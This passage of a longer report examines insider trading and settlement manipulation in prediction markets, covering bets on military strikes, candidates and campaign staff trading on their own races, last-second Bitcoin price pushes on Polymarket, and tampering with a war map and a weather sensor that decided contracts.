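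Gomez-Cram and colleagues also have a better way to separate skill from luck. They randomly reversed the direction of each account's bets 10,000 times, leaving the events, amounts and timing unchanged, and classed an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions. About 3% of accounts passed, while 29% made money without passing. Some accounts will pass any such test by luck, so the 3% means little by itself, but 44% of the skilled accounts passed again on a separate set of events, which is stronger evidence of skill. The method can't catch an insider who bets only once, because the researchers required at least ten events per account and a single bet leaves no second set of events to test.

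Showing that a trader was informed doesn't establish a crime. The trader might live near an air base and have seen the aircraft leave, be one of the five friends in the Israeli WhatsApp group, or have copied a wallet that looked informed. Bubblemaps' chief, Waisman, described nine accounts that made more than $2.4 million, almost entirely from bets on US military operations, with 98% accuracy. Asked about a link to the US government, he replied, "We have no evidence that they are military or Americans at all," ForkLog reported. Waisman also said the accounts placed small losing bets to avoid attention. That may be so, but ordinary wrong guesses would look the same, and an accusation is hard to disprove if both wins and losses are treated as signs of guilt.

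A flag is therefore a reason to investigate. The collective traced money to and from its Orcas and found that they relied on well-known exchanges more than other longshot bettors did. But it could often trace the money only as far as a wallet that pools many customers' funds, and tracing it further would take a subpoena.

### Looking for leaks in the price

Another approach ignores wallets and asks how much of a contract's price movement happened before the news. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, calls this the information leakage score:

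score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

A contract that opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents before the news and pays $1 scores 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.5, meaning half of the total rise came before the news. A high score doesn't identify anyone and could come from a leak or from good public reporting.

The score works poorly on contracts with deadlines, which include most of the suspected insider cases. Suppose a contract on a strike by the end of the month opens at 30 cents and falls to 5 cents as weeks pass without a strike. An hour before the strike, an insider's purchases raise the price to 10 cents. The score is (0.10 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about −0.29, even though the insider doubled the price.

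The score also depends on when the news is taken to have broken. For one contract about Iran, it was 0.113 using the time from press reports and −0.331 using the time from the contract's settlement.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tested a scoring method designed for deadlines on 12,708 markets. It produced scores for 88 of them, and only 12 of those scores held up when he slightly changed the assumed time of the news. His second check of the event dates matched the first exactly in 57.8% of cases, below his target of 90%.

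The method did even worse on known cases. It could score only one of the 32 markets in his list of publicly documented episodes, a market on US approval of Bitcoin funds. That market scored 0.012, which indicates almost no leak. The method couldn't classify the Iran and Venezuela contracts, largely because conditions such as "strike" and "custody" aren't met at a single, definite moment. He presents this as a finding about the method's limits. The low Bitcoin score doesn't rule out insider trading, since a modest insider purchase in a busy market may barely move the price.

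### Traders who follow suspected insiders

Other traders can see the same suspicious wallets that researchers see. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that around major military events, Orcas bet first and whales and bots followed. Hours before the June 2025 strike, an Orca bet on US action, and then a bot put $200,000 and a whale $100,000 on the same outcome, according to Gillison. Bots and whales that had never made a longshot bet also joined in ahead of the February 2026 strikes. The collective says Orcas earn the best returns on their money, but the richer whales and bots take most of the total profit.

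The large accounts could plausibly have copied the small ones, as some bots are built to spot likely insider bets and alert their users. But the order of the trades doesn't prove this, because the owners of the small accounts could have heard a rumour or seen a price rise an hour before the owners of the large ones did.

The Orca label is also a problem, because the collective applies it only after a wallet has won. When the bet is placed, the only signal available to a bot is a new wallet making a large bet at long odds. If bots copy such bets, they should also have copied many that lost. Evidence that bots follow similar bets whatever the outcome, and buy less heavily at other times, would make the case for copying much stronger.

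Copying also makes insiders harder to detect. A large trader who buys ten minutes after an insider has nearly the same timing, price and profit, so a screen based on those measures may flag both.

### What an enemy could learn

David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the collective, thinks it would be naive to assume that foreign intelligence services aren't monitoring these markets. In October 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, warned that hostile services can use troops' bets to anticipate American movements, targets and timing (Stassis, *Pentagon cautions personnel against betting using insider information*, 2026). Israel's security establishment said in February that such gambling poses "a real security risk" to military operations (Reuters, *Israel indicts reservist, civilian over betting on military operations*, 2026).

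An intelligence service faces the same false alarms as a researcher, but it can act on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs. An air defence commander who sees several new wallets buying "yes" on a strike that night may decide that a one-in-six chance justifies waking the crews and moving a senior officer. A service could also combine the bets with satellite images and intercepted messages, which most researchers don't have.

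It is unclear how much warning these bets could have given. Magamyman's first trade came 71 minutes before the news, but the bombing presumably started before it was reported, so the warning would have been shorter. The market price still implied only a 17% chance of a strike, so an Iranian officer who looked only at the price would have learned little. Trades from the suspicious wallets were more informative, and some came earlier. Nieberg describes Orca bets placed about 48 hours before the 2026 strikes, which would be long enough to disperse aircraft or hide equipment.

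No public evidence shows that an enemy has used a bet in this way, but an intelligence service that had done so would keep it secret. The target of a raid would also have to consider that the bets might be deceptive. A government planning a raid could spend a few thousand dollars on "yes" shares for the wrong night, and after a few false alarms the target would have much less reason to trust such bets.

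The collective recommends identity checks for all bettors and a hold on suspicious payouts, but argues that only a ban on the riskiest contracts would solve the problem. Some members of Congress have responded with bills such as the DEATH BETS Act. In the Israeli case, identity checks alone would have revealed the civilian but not the officer who allegedly supplied the secret. The collective also suggests a more limited remedy, which is to offer fewer contracts with exact dates. A bet that a strike will happen this year reveals much less than a bet that it will happen tonight.

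The case for leaving the signal in place is that civilians can read it too, so an insider's purchase that pushed up the price could, in principle, save lives. Waisman said that during the strikes on Iran, people checked Polymarket to decide whether to spend the night in bunkers. This can be sensible even when the price is a poor forecast. A family that goes to a shelter loses some sleep, so it might well go when the chance of an attack rises from 2% to 17%.

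But the price is an unreliable warning for families because it may be wrong in either direction. It would have misled those who stayed at home on February 28 because it was only 17%, and anyone with money could lower it before an attack. The warning also cannot be limited to civilians. If the price rises enough to send them to a shelter, the air defence crews of the military nearby can see it too, and may then shoot down pilots who serve with the person who placed the bet.

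## Candidates, campaign staff and unpublished polls

Elections are among the political contracts with the lowest risk of insider trading, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, because the public decides the result. But the price of an election contract can move many times before the vote, often on news that someone knew early, such as a pollster with an unpublished poll or a candidate about to withdraw. A trader with that knowledge can profit by buying before the news and selling after it, without knowing who will win.

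Exchanges also offer smaller contracts on campaign questions whose answers the staff already know. CNN listed some of these questions in October 2026, as quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026): what Vice President JD Vance would say in Ohio, whether the Texas Senate candidates would debate that week, and whom Barack Obama would endorse next.

### Candidates who bet on themselves

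In April 2026 Kalshi fined three congressional candidates for trading on their own races and suspended each for five years. The fines below come from Kalshi's announcement, and the bets come from *Kalshi fines and suspends 3 congressional candidates* (Bedayn and Riddle, 2026).

| Candidate | Race | Bet | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Klein | US House, Minnesota | $50 | $539.85 |
| Ezekiel Enriquez | US House, Texas | under $100 | $784.20 |
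| Mark Moran | US Senate, Virginia | $100, by his own account | $6,229.30 |

Bets this small suggest curiosity or a wish for publicity more than a plan to make money. Klein, a state senator, said he was "curious about how it worked" and apologised. He co-sponsors a Minnesota bill to ban most betting on prediction markets, and said he saw no inconsistency between the bill and his bet. Enriquez finished 11th in his primary with 1.4% of the vote.

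Moran said he wanted to draw attention to the influence of companies like Kalshi on elections. Kalshi says his fine was larger because he stopped replying after admitting the violation. Moran says it was larger because he refused a settlement that would have made him post a statement on X.

Representative Mike Levin, a California Democrat, called the penalties "a parking ticket". Klein paid nearly 11 times his $50 stake, but that is a trivial sum for a congressional campaign. It is unclear whether the CFTC looked at any of the cases. Kalshi's announcement mentions referrals to federal authorities in more serious matters, "which didn't happen here", but a company spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that Kalshi had referred Enriquez's case to the CFTC.

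In February Kalshi also fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 after he told supporters that he had bet on himself. The CFTC took no action, which the law firm Katten found unsurprising given the small sums. In August Kalshi penalised another candidate, according to Roll Call's *North Carolina candidate in battleground race penalized for betting on her campaign* (2026).

### What a candidate can control

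Kalshi's rules bar anyone with influence over an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". The obvious worry is that a candidate will bet on losing and then withdraw. Suppose "no" shares on a Senate candidate cost 60 cents. She buys 20,000 for $12,000, leaves the race and collects $20,000. Her $8,000 profit comes from people who bought "yes" expecting the voters to decide the outcome, unaware that she planned to withdraw.

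Few politicians with a 40% chance of a Senate seat would give it up for $8,000, though. A hopeless candidate would withdraw more readily, but at a 2% chance of winning the "no" shares cost 98 cents, and $12,000 of them would earn only $245. Contracts on who wins are therefore fairly well protected, because the candidates most willing to withdraw would earn the least from it. Contracts on who will run are much easier to exploit, because an obscure person can settle one by filing the papers. Moran first bet on himself in a market on who would seek office in 2026, and traded again once he had announced.

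Because people can't misappropriate their own plans, the CFTC has turned to charging manipulation. On July 31, 2026, it settled its first manipulation case over a prediction market, finding that former congressman George Santos had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. According to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026), Santos bought "yes" shares, asked his followers on X which suit he should wear, and sold after the price rose. The next day he posted a video insisting he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he began buying "no". On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching from an airport, and sold again.

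He agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and stay off CFTC-registered exchanges for three years. Kalshi also banned him for life and imposed a penalty of $71,356, four times the profit it calculated, according to its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action*.

The misleading posts made the Santos case easier to bring. A candidate who bought "no" and then withdrew without public comment would have broken Kalshi's rule just as clearly, but it is less certain that the CFTC could treat that conduct as manipulation.

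### Staff with early sight of a poll

Campaign staff have less power over the outcome than candidates do, but they regularly see information that moves prices. In May 2026 NPR (2026) interviewed a staff member on a statewide campaign in the South who had heard about an unreleased poll by an outside group. The poll put their candidate far ahead, while one prediction market had the candidate losing by double digits. The staffer and some colleagues bought shares and sold them at a higher price after the poll came out. "The most I've ever made is thousands," the staffer said. NPR checked the trade against market data.

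A second staffer, from the East Coast, had not traded but described colleagues who used polls to "make a quick $5,000", especially in the early 2020s. Both staffers described the practice as ordinary in their own campaigns, but two anonymous accounts can't establish how common it is, and only the first staffer's is supported by trading data.

Jeff Le Riche, a former CFTC trial lawyer, told NPR that a campaign staffer's trade on an unpublished poll could be insider trading if the staffer had a duty not to use the poll. He would look for that duty first in the employment agreement and the exchange's user agreement. Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, was more doubtful, saying that the agency had not tried a series of such cases and that courts had not clearly settled whether insider trading law applies to them. In the spring the Senate voted to bar senators and their staff from these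 markets, but that rule doesn't cover people who work only for a campaign.

### Whose secret a poll is

A campaign that pays for a poll owns the result, so the campaign itself deceives nobody if it uses the result to bet, just as an airline deceives nobody by trading on its own plans. Similarly, the French trader who bet on Trump in 2024 commissioned a private poll from YouGov, The Free Press reported.

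A campaign worker or polling firm employee who secretly bets on the same poll is misusing the employer's information. If the campaign manager had approved the worker's bet, there would probably be no deception and no misappropriation. A written ban on betting makes the duty to the employer easy to prove. Representative Seth Moulton's campaign added one to its staff handbook.

The Southern staffer's trade is harder to classify. The poll came from outside the campaign and reached the staffer as a tip, so the wronged party would be the poll's owner. Prosecutors would probably have to show that somebody broke a duty by passing the poll on and that the staffer knew about the breach. The staffer later bet again using the campaign's internal polling, which looks more like a textbook case of insider trading.

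Kalshi's rules avoid most of this. They ban traders with influence over an event and forbid trading on material nonpublic information about it. A campaign that used its own unpublished poll to bet would break both rules. Taken literally, the second rule would also forbid the French trader's method, though Hanson's argument for prediction markets depends on people paying for private research.

### Screening thousands of people

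Any of the employees, pollsters, consultants, lawyers, donors and volunteers involved in a race for Congress may see an unpublished poll. There must be thousands of these people across the country, and no exchange has a list of them.

Campaigns report their spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), including payments to some named staff. Since May, Kalshi has compared those names with its customers' names. It said in July that it had blocked "dozens" of staffers from betting on their own candidates. At least one staffer named in the FEC records still managed to trade, according to NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races*. Two former FEC commissioners pointed out that the records also omit many people who work on campaigns, such as volunteers, pollsters and subcontractors. The records don't cover state and city races either.

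Polymarket relies more on investigation. A week before the midterms, its head of investigations, Shana Bautista, said the company had examined "dozens" of bets related to them. At least two of those cases were referred to the CFTC, according to one unnamed person familiar with the investigations, cited in NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). The traders' identities and alleged conduct are not public.

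Bautista, a former FBI official, said her system combines social media, FEC records and data from crypto companies and banks, and produces hundreds of alerts a day. Even 200 a day would mean 12 or 13 for each member of her team of 16, so most alerts can get only a brief look. She also said her team had never worked on a case in which it couldn't "identify, potentially, who these people are". However, a potential identification is not proof, and her claim covers only the cases the team chose to pursue.

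### The bets before a Times/Siena poll

The most detailed public dispute over a midterm bet began on November 6, 2026, three days after the vote, when The New York Times reported that Vanderbilt University researchers had flagged large, profitable bets on the Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan. The trader had placed them before the release of polls that favoured the candidates he or she had backed. The trader gained more than $77,000 on bets placed about an hour before the Times and Siena, its academic polling partner, published a poll.

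A large bet placed an hour before a major poll, on the candidate the poll then helps, could mean that the trader saw the poll early, but a frequent trader will eventually make such a bet by chance. In a hypothetical race, suppose ten notable polls appear at random times in the last 30 days, and half of them help the candidate a trader has backed. A bet at a random moment has a 5 in 720 chance, or 0.7%, of falling in the hour before a helpful poll. Someone who makes 50 bets has about a 29% chance of at least one such coincidence. Assessing whether a well-timed bet points to a leak therefore requires looking at the trader's other bets.

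Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, examined those other bets for The Block and found that the account's linked wallets had a long history of large, risky trades, which the Times had not reported. The wallet was therefore not opened for a single bet, though its owner could still have received a leak.

The trader also kept the shares until Election Day. Someone who buys at 40 cents with an advance copy of a poll, and sees the price reach 46 cents on its release, can sell for a nearly safe profit of six cents. Keeping the shares after that means betting on the election result. The Southern staffer sold, as one would expect. But a trader who believed the poll might reasonably hold, so keeping the shares is only moderate evidence against a leak. Because the trader held through the election, where most of the risk lay, the $77,000 is a poor measure of what a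 leaked poll would have been worth.

The trader placed a Michigan bet while Times/Siena interviewers were still at work. There was no final result to leak yet, but somebody at the polling operation could have seen partial figures. The Times had acknowledged both this and the decision to hold.

In the Nebraska case, Abrams matched blockchain deposits to trades on Kalshi and found that the same person may have bet $153,000 on Kalshi about ten minutes after the poll came out. Someone who had known the result an hour earlier would have had good reason to place that bet before the poll's release, when the price was lower. But the match is uncertain, and a delay in moving money to Kalshi could also explain why the bet came after the poll. Two experts who reviewed Abrams's findings said the evidence didn't strongly suggest foul play.

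That reading seems fair. The blockchain can't link the trader to anyone who had seen the results. If investigators found such a link, the Supreme Court's 1987 decision on a newspaper's unpublished articles would give prosecutors a fairly strong legal basis for a case. No regulator or exchange appears to have published a finding on the bets.

### Trust in elections and the value of private polls

Half the states broadly ban betting on elections. The laws were meant to ensure that people vote for the candidate they think best, not the one they have money on, according to Fortune (2026). Kalshi has listed election contracts anyway since a federal court ruled in its favour in 2024. Election officials fear that widespread betting will further damage confidence in the results, according to PBS News' *2026's elections could test how skyrocketing trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026).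 One Pennsylvania county wants its election workers' oath to cover prediction-market trading, according to Tupikova's *US Election Officials Move to Bar Poll Workers From Trading* (2026).

Insider betting gives the public reason to be suspicious. A staff member who holds "no" shares will profit if the candidate loses, and one who holds "yes" shares has a reason to time the release of a flattering poll. Sethi, the economist who first suspected the French trader of manipulation, adds that the odds can be self-fulfilling, because a candidate who seems to be losing momentum may go on to lose support. In a passage quoted by Good Authority, the political scientist Andy Hall imagines a tied presidential race in 2028 in which one candidate's price jumps for no visible reason, CNN reports every move, and the other party says the market is rigged.

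Suspicion can also spread without any bet. In August 2026 a 21-year-old man released fake polls, including one of the Los Angeles mayoral race that Mayor Karen Bass shared. Many people assumed he was trying to move the odds, but he said it was a social experiment. According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), Kalshi found no bets by him on those races and Polymarket found no account. Kalshi's spokesman called the markets "a filter for misinformation" because they "barely reacted at all" while news outlets treated the poll as real, but this is a single favourable case that Kalshi chose.

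The argument for letting informed people trade is that campaigns know things voters don't. Campaigns tend to publish the polls that flatter them and keep the rest private, so a staffer who sells on a bad internal poll brings the price closer to the truth. This could matter most in small races with few public polls, but those markets hold very little money. In August, 87% of the congressional markets in the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) held less than $10,000. A single trader could move the price in such a market with little money, whether a well-informed staffer correcting it or a badly informed or dishonest bettor distorting it.

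The Southern staffer's first bet pushed the price towards a poll that the staffer thought was wrong, because the profit depended on how other traders would react to the poll. An insider who plans to sell within a day is betting on how the price will move, which can differ a good deal from how the election will turn out. The staffer's later bet, based on internal polling that the staffer believed, probably made the price more accurate.

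## Bitcoin contracts and the manipulation of a settlement price

A trader who bets on the price of Bitcoin can move that price by buying Bitcoin, while one who bets on an election can do little to change the result. Since February 12, 2026, Polymarket has run a contract on whether Bitcoin will go up over the next five minutes, with a new round starting every five minutes, day and night. In March, *Betting on 5-minute swings on Bitcoin price are the hot new thing* (Garcia, 2026) described such bets as a new trend.

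In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found signs that some traders were pushing Bitcoin's price in the last seconds of a round to make their bets pay. They posted the first version on June 30, and Bloomberg reported it on July 15 as a Stanford study. Two weeks later, Polymarket announced that it would change how it settles these contracts.

An "up" share pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the round at or above its starting price; otherwise the "down" share pays. Until August, Polymarket took one reading at the start and one at the end from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many crypto exchanges. A push on Binance, the largest exchange, tends to move the combined price too, because other traders profit from any gap between exchanges and so close it quickly. A manipulator therefore may not need to trade on every exchange. In 85% of 5,553 rounds checked,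 Binance's price finished on the winning side of the starting price. The mismatches came in rounds where Bitcoin had hardly moved.

In the median round, about 105,000 shares traded, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin traded on Binance in the same five minutes. One round on July 30 drew 1,006 traders, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades. The contract is small compared with the Bitcoin market it depends on, but a manipulator needs to move Bitcoin's price only slightly, and only at the end of the round. In the median round the price changed by 0.066%, or $66 if one bitcoin costs $100,000.

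### When a push pays

A trader who holds "up" shares gains on average from buying Bitcoin just before settlement if

N × Δp × $1 > C,

where N is the number of shares held, Δp is the rise in their chance of winning, and C is the cost of moving the price of Bitcoin. C isn't the whole sum spent on Bitcoin, because the trader can sell it again once the round is over. It is the loss on that purchase and sale, plus fees.

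In an example with invented numbers, Bitcoin starts a round at $100,000 and stands at $99,990 with ten seconds left, which gives "up" a 30% chance. A trader holds 10,000 "up" shares, each of which pays $1 if "up" wins. The trader buys $2 million of Bitcoin, which lifts the price by $30 and raises the chance to 80%. The shares are now worth 10,000 × 0.5 × $1 = $5,000 more on average. If buying and reselling the Bitcoin costs 0.15% of the $2 million, or $3,000, the trader gains $2,000 on average. The trader would lose money with fewer than 6,000 shares, or if "up" already had a 99% chance, because the purchase could then add at most one cent a share, or $100.

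Hanson's argument that manipulators make prices more accurate depends on their losing money. But a trader who can make a bet on Bitcoin's price come true by trading Bitcoin may lose money on those trades and still make an overall profit.

In their mathematical model, Dai and colleagues find that the manipulator does best by holding back, because traders on the Bitcoin exchange who expect pushes treat a late purchase as less informative and raise the price less in response. The smaller response also hurts honest buyers of the contract. When Bitcoin has dipped early in a round, a genuine late purchase lifts the price less than it should, and "up" wins less often. In the paper's numerical example, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a share that wins 47% of the time. That result assumes that the people quoting Bitcoin prices watch orders on Polymarket. Some may, but many probably don't because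 the contract is so small.

### Bursts in the last ten seconds

The researchers looked for pushes by splitting each five minutes of Binance trading into 30 ten-second slices and measuring the gap in each between dollars spent buying Bitcoin and dollars received from selling it. They compared the last slice with the first 25, both before Polymarket offered any of these short contracts (July 1 to October 8, 2025) and after the five-minute contract began (February 12 to April 8, 2026).

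Before the launch, trading in the last ten seconds of a round looked like trading in the rest of it. After the launch, one-sided trading in those seconds, measured relative to the rest of the round, was about 50% higher than in 2025. About a tenth of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas in 2025 it had not reversed. A move caused by real news about Bitcoin would have lasted longer.

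Under the profit condition, pushes should come mostly in close rounds, and they did. In about 6% of rounds, an "up" share still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. The burst in these rounds was about 3.9 times as large as in the others, and a quarter of the price move reversed. This comparison is better evidence than the before-and-after one, since anything else that changed on Binance between 2025 and 2026 should have affected close and decided rounds alike.

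The next step was to pick out individual rounds. For each one the researchers calculated

push intensity = one-sided trading in the last ten seconds / median one-sided trading in the first 25 slices,

and labelled the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 rounds, as manipulated. In these rounds the final burst averaged $1.7 million. They fell disproportionately at night and on weekends, when fewer people trade and a given purchase moves the price further. The 10% cut-off is a convention, so it doesn't mean that traders manipulated a tenth of all rounds.

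When a burst went against a side with at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal rounds. However, a large honest order would have the same effect. In these near-certain rounds, 304 bursts went against the favourite and 300 went in its favour. Someone holding shares in a side that is already 95% likely to win has almost no reason to spend money helping it. Large orders unconnected with Polymarket would produce a roughly even split, so the 1,613 rounds probably include a good deal of ordinary trading.

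### Who took the money

Polymarket's public record shows what each wallet won or lost. Dai and colleagues called a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the 1,613 rounds and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of 243,155 wallets, 821 met the test.

| Group | Wallets | Result in the 1,613 rounds | Result in the other 14,460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
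| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Market makers here are wallets that mostly post standing offers on both sides and end each round with little money at stake in the outcome. The labelled wallets gained about $10,000 each, while everyone else lost about $31 a wallet, which few people would notice. Across 20 combinations of thresholds, from three to 20 rounds and from $500 to $10,000 in profit, the labelled group's gains ranged from $4.1 million to $10 million, and ordinary traders paid most of it every time.

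These gains leave out fees on Polymarket and, more importantly, the cost of trading on Binance. The labelled wallets made about $5,100 per round, which is 0.3% of the average $1.7 million burst. If their owners paid for the bursts, at a cost of 0.1% to buy and 0.1% to sell, they would have spent about $3,400 of the $5,100 on trading. The true profit could be far below $8.2 million, although ordinary traders would have lost just as much.

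It is not known whether the same people made the Binance trades and the winning bets. Binance doesn't publish its customers' trades by name, and *Polymarket's Five-Minute Markets Open to Manipulation, Paper Finds* notes that the researchers neither proved intent nor linked Binance accounts to the winning bets. Some of the 821 may have noticed the bursts and bet alongside whoever was causing them. Others may have been lucky, because the test selects wallets by their profits. Their breaking even in other rounds doesn't rule this out, since lucky traders would also do well only in the rounds used to choose them.

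### Could it be hedging?

The main innocent explanation is that market makers were hedging. A market maker who has sold many "up" shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. This buying would also have started when the contract did, peaked in close rounds and reversed afterwards, since a hedger has no special knowledge of Bitcoin's future price. Most of the evidence above therefore fits hedging nearly as well as manipulation.

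Dai and colleagues argue against the hedging explanation partly from the size of the trades. In rounds with an upward burst, market makers as a group entered the last ten seconds having sold only about 1,350 more "up" shares than they held, so they could lose at most about $1,350. Using $1.7 million of Bitcoin to hedge that loss seems absurd.

Buying Bitcoin as a hedge could make sense for these market makers, but only if they can trade it almost free. In a tied round with seconds left, a 0.02% rise in Bitcoin might take an "up" share from 50 to 85 cents and cost them about $470. To offset that loss, they would need about $2.4 million of Bitcoin. If buying and reselling that much cost even 0.06%, the hedge would cost $1,440, more than the most they could lose without it.

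The timing of the purchases also makes hedging a less likely explanation. Market makers' exposure built up steadily through the round, so a careful hedger would have bought some Bitcoin along the way, but net buying on Binance was close to zero until the last minute or so. Manipulation remains the more likely explanation for the bursts in close rounds, though the evidence is weaker for any particular round or wallet.

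### Polymarket's switch to an average price

On July 30, 2026, Polymarket announced that it would settle on average prices instead of single readings. From August 7, the fifteen-minute and four-hour contracts used a 60-second average, and the five-minute contract used a 30-second average. A week later, the five-minute contract moved to 60 seconds. The starting price is now an average too.

A push in the last ten seconds moves a 60-second average by only a sixth as much as it moves the price. In the invented example, lifting Bitcoin by $30 would raise the average by $5, and a trader who started $10 short would still be $5 short. Raising the average by $30 would take a $180 push. If that needed six times as much Bitcoin, at the same 0.15%, it would cost $18,000 to gain at most $5,000. The real cost would be higher, because the trader would pay a higher price for each extra purchase. The trader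 could instead hold the price up for the whole minute, but that would give everyone else a minute to sell at the inflated price.

The November 2026 version of the paper compares 79 days on either side of the change.

| Five-minute Bitcoin contract | May 20 to August 6 | August 14 to October 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra one-sided trading in the last ten seconds, relative to 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| How often a 90% favourite lost when a burst went against it | 27.1% | 2.5% |
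| How often a 90% favourite lost in normal rounds | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit in burst rounds of the 921 wallets labelled before the change | $7.4 million | $8,000 |
| Money traded per round | $35,600 | $22,600 |

Bursts were also no longer larger in close rounds. This is the most convincing result, since it doesn't depend on choosing wallets by their past profits. The fall from $7.4 million to $8,000 is more striking but less informative, because wallets chosen for their past winnings would be expected to do worse afterwards under any settlement rule.

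The later data give a rough idea of how much that kind of selection matters. The researchers looked for traders who had adapted by spreading their push on the price over the whole minute. They applied the same profit test to the tenth of rounds with the most one-sided trading in that minute, and it picked out 184 wallets with $1.1 million in profits. These wallets did about as well in other rounds, so they didn't look like manipulators. Adjusted for the fall in trading, their profits come to about $1.8 million, roughly a quarter of the earlier $7.4 million, so selection alone probably doesn't explain the other three quarters.

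Dai and colleagues also recommend longer contracts. These give Bitcoin more time to move well away from its starting price, so fewer rounds end close enough for a push to change the outcome. As evidence, they cite the fifteen-minute contract, which began in October 2025 and raised one-sided trading in the final ten seconds by only about 7%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, and much weaker than the case for averaging. Nearly 4% of those fifteen-minute rounds were still close ten seconds before the end, compared with 6% for the shorter contract, and even the close ones had only a modest burst. After the five-minute contract arrived, when a fifteen-minute round was close but the five-minute round ending at the same moment was not, the burst was about three times as large as at the end of other fifteen-minute rounds. That estimate, from an appendix, rests on only 132 rounds, but it suggests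 that traders learned the tactic in early 2026 and used it on both contracts, not that fifteen minutes was long enough to stop them.

### What carries over to news contracts

The lesson applies most directly to other contracts on prices. Kalshi has offered fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver since August 2026. CME Group, a large derivatives exchange, settles its hourly event contracts on an average over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's new yes-or-no options on a share index settle on the price from its closing auction, which pools many people's orders, so the price is hard for one trader to move.

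The same profit condition applies to news contracts, but C becomes the cost of changing the event or the record of it, including the risk of punishment. Suppose a $4,500 bribe would get a false resignation notice onto the city's website and raise the chance that "the mayor resigns" pays out from 5% to 95%. If each "yes" share pays $1, the bribe is profitable on average for anyone holding more than 5,000 of them. Traders have targeted maps, sensors and reporters whose output decides a contract.

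Such interference is much harder to measure. The Bitcoin contract produced 16,000 near-identical rounds in eight weeks, and anyone could check the Bitcoin price second by second. An event such as a mayor's resignation happens only once, and there is usually no market price whose reversal ten seconds later would show that something was wrong. An investigator has to find out what happened to the website, and may have nothing to compare it with.

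Averaging over 60 seconds doesn't work for a resignation either, because there is no number to average. An exchange could require two independent sources, which would make a false record more expensive to arrange, or delay payment long enough for someone to correct the record. It could also limit how many shares each person may hold. In the mayor example, a limit of 5,000 shares would make the bribe unprofitable, provided the exchange can tell when several wallets belong to one person. None of these measures would help if the mayor held the shares and actually resigned.

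## Disputed outcomes and pressure on the sources that decide them

In November 2025 someone altered a Washington think tank's map of the war in Ukraine, and people who had bet on a Russian advance collected winnings even though the advance hadn't happened. This is the closest real case to the false resignation notice on the mayor's website.

### The map of Myrnohrad

The contract asked whether Russia would capture a road junction in the town of Myrnohrad by 11:59 p.m. New York time on November 15. It was settled using the interactive map of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), whose staff shade Russian-held ground in red. According to the rules on Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, red on any part of the junction was enough for a "yes", even if Russia later lost the ground. A brief edit to the map could therefore decide the contract. The rules also excluded "temporary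 glitches or errors in the map", but the contract still paid "yes".

The false advance was gone from the map by the next morning, after the winning bettors had received their money. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), published on November 17, too late to help the losers, the Institute for the Study of War apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of November 15–16. 404 Media, which first reported the affair in *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, dates the edit most of a day earlier.

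Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports a top return of 33,000%, which implies that some winning shares had cost about 0.3 cents each. It also reports that users put $1.3 million into the market. Struct shows $289,000 in trading by 576 traders for the November 15 deadline alone, so the $1.3 million probably covers several deadlines. The headline of Nasha Niva's *Institute for the Study of War Employee Edited Combat Map* (2025) describes the $1.3 million as one person's winnings, which looks like a misreading.

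On November 18 ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW has not confirmed this. The timing of the edit strongly suggests that a bet motivated it, but there is no public evidence that the researcher held any shares or took money from someone who did.

ISW and DeepState, the Ukrainian mapping project that the Myrnohrad rules named as the backup source, both object to any use of their maps for betting. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025), nearly 100 Polymarket contracts on the war were open in mid-November, with almost $100 million at stake. Neither group has an obvious way to stop an exchange from citing a public map. ISW now posts a note on its map while editors are working and another when the day's version is final,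 so an exchange could settle only on the final version. A dishonest employee could still falsify the final map, but colleagues would have more time to notice.

### A temperature spike at a Paris airport

Polymarket's daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris depended on a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, the temperature there shot up and quickly fell back. A handful of new accounts won heavily on those two days, DL News reported.

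The French weather service, Météo-France, complained to the airport police that someone had tampered with an automated data processing system, citing sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". Those are much stronger evidence of tampering than the bets. Trading on each day's contract was more than double the usual amount for April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), but a freak temperature would attract extra trading even without tampering.

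People online suggested that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer on the sensor. NPR (2026) reported that one trader deleted their Polymarket account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. This looks suspicious, but the authorities have not publicly linked any bettor to the sensor.

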